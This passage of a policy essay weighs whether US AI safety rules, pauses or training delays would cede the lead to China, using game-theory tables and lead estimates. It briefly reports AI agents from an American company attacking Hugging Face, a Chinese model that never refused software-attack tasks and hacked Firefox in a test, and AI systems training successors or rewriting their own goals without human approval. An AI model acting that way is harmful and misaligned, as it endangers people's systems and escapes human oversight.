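People disagree about whether Amodei's demands on chips made agreement less likely. Supporters of export controls argue that a country can't bring a rival to negotiate by giving up an advantage first. A country that expects to lose a race has good reason to accept a deal that ends it, while a country with plenty of chips may prefer to keep competing. On this view, the controls that Chinese commentators resent could eventually make Beijing agree.

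The argument works only if China can gain something by agreeing. A negotiator might offer to relax some controls once inspectors confirmed that both sides were keeping to a limit, or propose the limit first and tighten controls only if China refused. China would have little to gain under a plan to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, because it would have to slow down and remain behind.

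Neither country could rely on the other's promise alone. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a pause would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a large data centre, but they would have more trouble detecting a training method that gets the same result from fewer chips. Even if China's leaders wanted a slowdown, they might therefore refuse to join one because they doubted that the United States would comply.

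| Possible arrangement | Who has proposed it | Chinese response by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share warnings about incidents, with no limit on pace | Both governments | Agreed, but not visibly working yet |
| Slow down together while the US keeps or tightens chip controls | Amodei | Hostile, mainly towards the parts about China |
| Limit only capabilities that both sides define as dangerous | State television's post raised "possible regulation"; neither government has made a formal offer | Untested |
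| Slow down together while the US relaxes some chip controls | Neither government | Untested |

Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause is probably right if it means pausing alone or on Amodei's terms, but the evidence doesn't show that China would reject every possible slowdown. Other governments are also reluctant. Trump called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy, and Hsiao reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

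A narrow American offer would test China's willingness to slow down better than further commentary. Washington could propose, for example, that neither country let an AI system train its successor without human approval. Yao and Zhang have already signed a statement supporting this, and Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is similar. If Beijing refused an official offer this narrow, with no new chip controls attached, the case that it rejects every slowdown would be much stronger. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but Trump's opposition to global rules makes such an offer unlikely.

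## Whether regulation at home would hand China the lead

Even if China refused an offer that narrow, and its companies tested their models only as far as the registration rules require, it wouldn't follow that the United States should leave its own companies alone. That conclusion also depends on the claim that regulation would give China the lead, which may be true of some measures and false of others, because the time they take varies widely.

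Testing and transparency rules, such as California's SB 53, require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish how they do so. A short delay postpones a training run or release by days or weeks. An open-ended pause stops the training of stronger models until someone can show they would be safe. Johnson was talking about a moratorium when he warned that America would lose its edge, but opponents of SB 1047 had made much the same argument against a testing bill.

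### Two versions of the race

A simple game shows when the argument against a pause holds. The United States and China each choose between restraint and racing. Suppose leading in AI is worth 100 points to a country, finishing level 60 and finishing behind 20, while a catastrophe leaves both with zero. If both hold back, they finish level and there is no catastrophe. These numbers and the probabilities that follow are invented.

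Suppose first that the danger is small, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 20% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 90 points, or 90% of 100. Each cell gives the American score first.

| Small danger | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 90 points by racing and 60 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 48 by racing and 18 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of China's behaviour wouldn't change the decision. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 48 each, although both would get 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could get both countries to 60, but either would gain 30 points by cheating, so it would need very good inspectors.

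Now suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if one country races and 60% if both do.

| Large danger | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 10 | 24, 24 |

If China holds back, racing is now worth only 50 to the United States, so it would rather hold back too and get 60. If China races, the United States still prefers to race, which is worth 24, than to hold back, which is worth 10. Each side wants to match the other, so the US choice depends on what it expects China to do. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if Washington thinks China is more than 58% likely to do the same.

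Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause settles whether the United States should race only if that decision depends on what China does. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is small should want to race even if Beijing offered to stop, so the remark adds nothing to their case.

The case for joint restraint also depends on how much a lead is worth. If a lead is worth 100 points, joint restraint beats racing alone only when the chance of catastrophe is above 40%. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says that the electricity race made Thomas Edison rich but left the balance of power unchanged. If AI is more like electricity, leading might be worth 70 points and trailing 50, and joint restraint would beat racing alone once the chance of catastrophe passed about 14%.

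The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. If Washington thinks the danger is large and Beijing thinks it is small, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and America's best response is to race too. The two governments would then have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they could agree to slow down.

### Harm from one's own models

Holding back while China races is the better choice only if a second racer makes things much worse, and it isn't the better choice in either table. Suppose the danger from one racer stayed at 50% but the danger from two rose to 90%, perhaps because each company cuts its safety work when a rival is close behind. Racing against China would then be worth six points to the United States, and holding back would be worth ten. Few people think a second racer adds that much danger.

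Testing rules are much easier to justify, because they give up so little. If an American model could help a customer shut down a hospital's computers, testing it would take some of its developer's money and time but would prevent some attacks. A careless Chinese developer's model might cause attacks too, but it would do so whether or not the American company tested its own, so the choice depends on whether the attacks prevented are worth more than the time lost. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an American company, and Chinese caution would not have stopped them.

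This reasoning fails if the rules drive customers to the careless developer. The rules also don't help against people who already prefer a Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working software attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model's successor, GLM 5.3, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. American safeguards can do little about such attacks. They matter most for abilities that only the strongest closed models have, and for models that cause harm without anyone asking them to.

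### The American lead in months

Most recent estimates put the United States between four and twelve months ahead of China. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and level in hacking with an Anthropic model only four months older. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cybersecurity gap between the best open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be as long as nine months.

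Single tests give much more dramatic results. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best public American models at front-end coding, which covers the part of a program that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented this as a reset of the race. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the frontier at hacking.

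In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Later that month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, fewer of which are public. A commentary on 凤凰网 reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now scores 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Kimi model fell from fourth in the world under the old tests to twelfth under the new ones.

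CAISI's July results help explain such swings. On a set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. A test on which both models get nearly everything right can't show how far apart they are, so the harder tests are probably the better guide. The comparisons also leave out any model a company has kept internal.

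### Setting a delay against the lead

Anthropic has provided a test case by putting off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company would not start pretraining its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

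By contrast, in modelling by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Both figures can be right, because six weeks is the delay to one training run and two to three days is the effect on the date when AI becomes dangerous. That date depends on all the research done until then, and research continues while the training run is on hold. Anthropic's staff can still look for better training methods with help from the models they already have. If the postponed model would have made them 7% faster than those models do, going without it for 42 days would lose them about three days of progress.

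Pretraining is also only one source of improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A company that can't start a new pretraining run can put more effort into reinforcement learning. Partly for this reason, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a cap on pretraining useful but weaker than other ways to slow AI development.

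A shorter wait can cause a longer delay overall if it is repeated with every model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The table compares this delay with those from 60-day and 90-day waits.

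| Measure | Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's training delay, by Lifland's estimate | 3 days | 2% | 1% |
| The same delay, if every day of it counted | 42 days | 23% | 12% |
| 14-day wait for every new model, by Gould and Bostock's estimate | 37 days | 20% | 10% |
| 60-day wait for every new model, by the same estimate | 126 days | 69% | 35% |
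| One year with no progress | 365 days | 200% | 100% |

The shares hold only if every leading American company delays and Chinese companies keep up their pace. Anthropic acted alone, so if OpenAI or Google overtook it during those weeks, the American lead might not shrink. The 60-day rule, by contrast, could use up most of a six-month lead, and a government that feared China would have good reason to want Beijing to adopt the rule too.

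Lifland objects that a delay that shortens the lead by only three days also postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But Anthropic wanted the time for specific tasks, and better security for model weights is worth having regardless of how the delay affects when superintelligence arrives.

An open-ended pause would outlast the American lead on any estimate. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland agrees that the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have it resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. So a long pause by the United States alone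 would hand China the lead, and some of the strongest supporters of a pause accept this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### The price of testing rules

In late 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest estimate of what ordinary safety rules would cost. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed that a large company might spend $25 million on the same work. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but it would be 2.5% of a $1 billion run.

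Alexander's higher estimate is 1% of training costs, plus perhaps another 1% if later laws require outside audits and chips that report their location. He compares this with an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he considers worth one to two years. Losing 2% would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same amount of time, the American lead would shrink by three to six days.

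A newer count by Epoch AI supports the rough size of the advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

By this estimate, chip sales affect the American lead far more than safety tests do. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling advanced chips to China directly could cut the advantage to about two to one. An official worried about the lead should therefore focus much more on chip sales. David Sacks supported those sales while opposing safety regulation.

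Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would slow the United States down relative to China. Requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle into China, and modest rules now might prevent a disaster that would frighten Congress into passing much harsher ones.

Some of his readers thought 1% was far too low. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that location checks would force companies to re-engineer how they sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the computing power used in training, which costs more as companies build more data centres. That is correct, but a cap is a form of slowdown and belongs with the more expensive rows of the table. The example is still a fair warning that a movement that starts by asking for tests may later ask for limits.

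The reader who wrote about location checks also mentioned Europe, where politicians said the European Union's AI Act would help it compete, but the AI industry is still weak. Someone else asked for evidence that the AI rules were to blame, since European technology companies face many other obstacles. The reply was that European politicians now say the rules stifled growth. Their view deserves some weight, but it can't show how much of the weakness comes from the AI rules and how much from scarce capital or a fragmented market.

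Measuring costs in money can also miss delays. If the 30-day federal review became compulsory and officials used all of it, every new model would reach customers a month later, about a sixth of a six-month lead. The developer could keep using the model for its own research during the review, so the delay would hurt its sales more than its research. A rule that also barred internal use would set the developer back much more.

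### What China's catch-up shows

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the best-known early case against the claim that regulation at home would hand China the lead in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. They argued that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that their developers relied heavily on research from abroad. They expected censorship and the shortage of advanced chips to hold Chinese developers back further. They also argued that because Chinese laboratories were following American ones, slower progress in America would tend to slow China too.

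The part about China's weakness is much less accurate now. Sheehan recalls that when the rules on generative AI took effect two months later, China's best models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to widen. Chinese developers then closed much of the gap, despite early delays in approving chatbots.

Sheehan says regulation did not cause this. He gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power than to any policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and money to build on a large scale. He thinks American companies regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have far more capital and chips.

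DeepSeek is a counterexample to the claim that heavy regulation always stops a country from competing at the frontier. But it can't show whether or how much the rules slowed China's progress, because nobody can observe a China that didn't regulate. Without the rules, China might have drawn level in 2024. China's heaviest requirements, including vetting training data, also applied only to models offered to the public. And China was catching up, which is easier than leading because someone else has already found out what works.

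Chinese regulators enforced their rules more strictly in 2026, and a critic of regulation could blame this for the recent widening of the gap. That argument would be no better than crediting regulation with the earlier narrowing, because neither accounts for the role of chips.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Self-improvement is the best reason opponents of regulation have to worry about small delays. Suppose the first country to automate AI research makes progress ten times as fast as today. With a six-month lead, it would get five years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached the same point. If it were delayed by three days, it would lose one month out of those 60. That is a small loss, but if the lead were only a week, three days would be nearly half of it. For a country with a six-month lead, stopping for a full year would be a disaster, because its rival would get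 the five years of progress instead.

The commentary on 凤凰网 suggests that the growing use of AI to build AI is already one reason American companies have pulled ahead. If so, their lead may keep growing by itself, which would leave more room for tests and short delays. But a mistake about who was ahead would also have much worse consequences.

Copying could make the lead fragile in either case. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own chips, staff and data from those they get from America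 through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. If most Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing down America would also slow down China, as Toner, Xiao and Ding expected. If most of it is home-grown, China would keep advancing and eventually overtake the United States. Nobody has measured the split well enough to say which is closer to the truth.

A lead that China can copy is also a poor reason to hurry. If Chinese companies can reproduce each American advance within months, moving faster speeds up both countries and leaves the gap much as it was. A thief who stole the weights of the best American model could erase the lead in a day. Better security would protect the lead more than cutting a few days of testing, and some safety measures improve security. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they secure unreleased weights, and Anthropic is using part of its six-week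 delay to secure its own.
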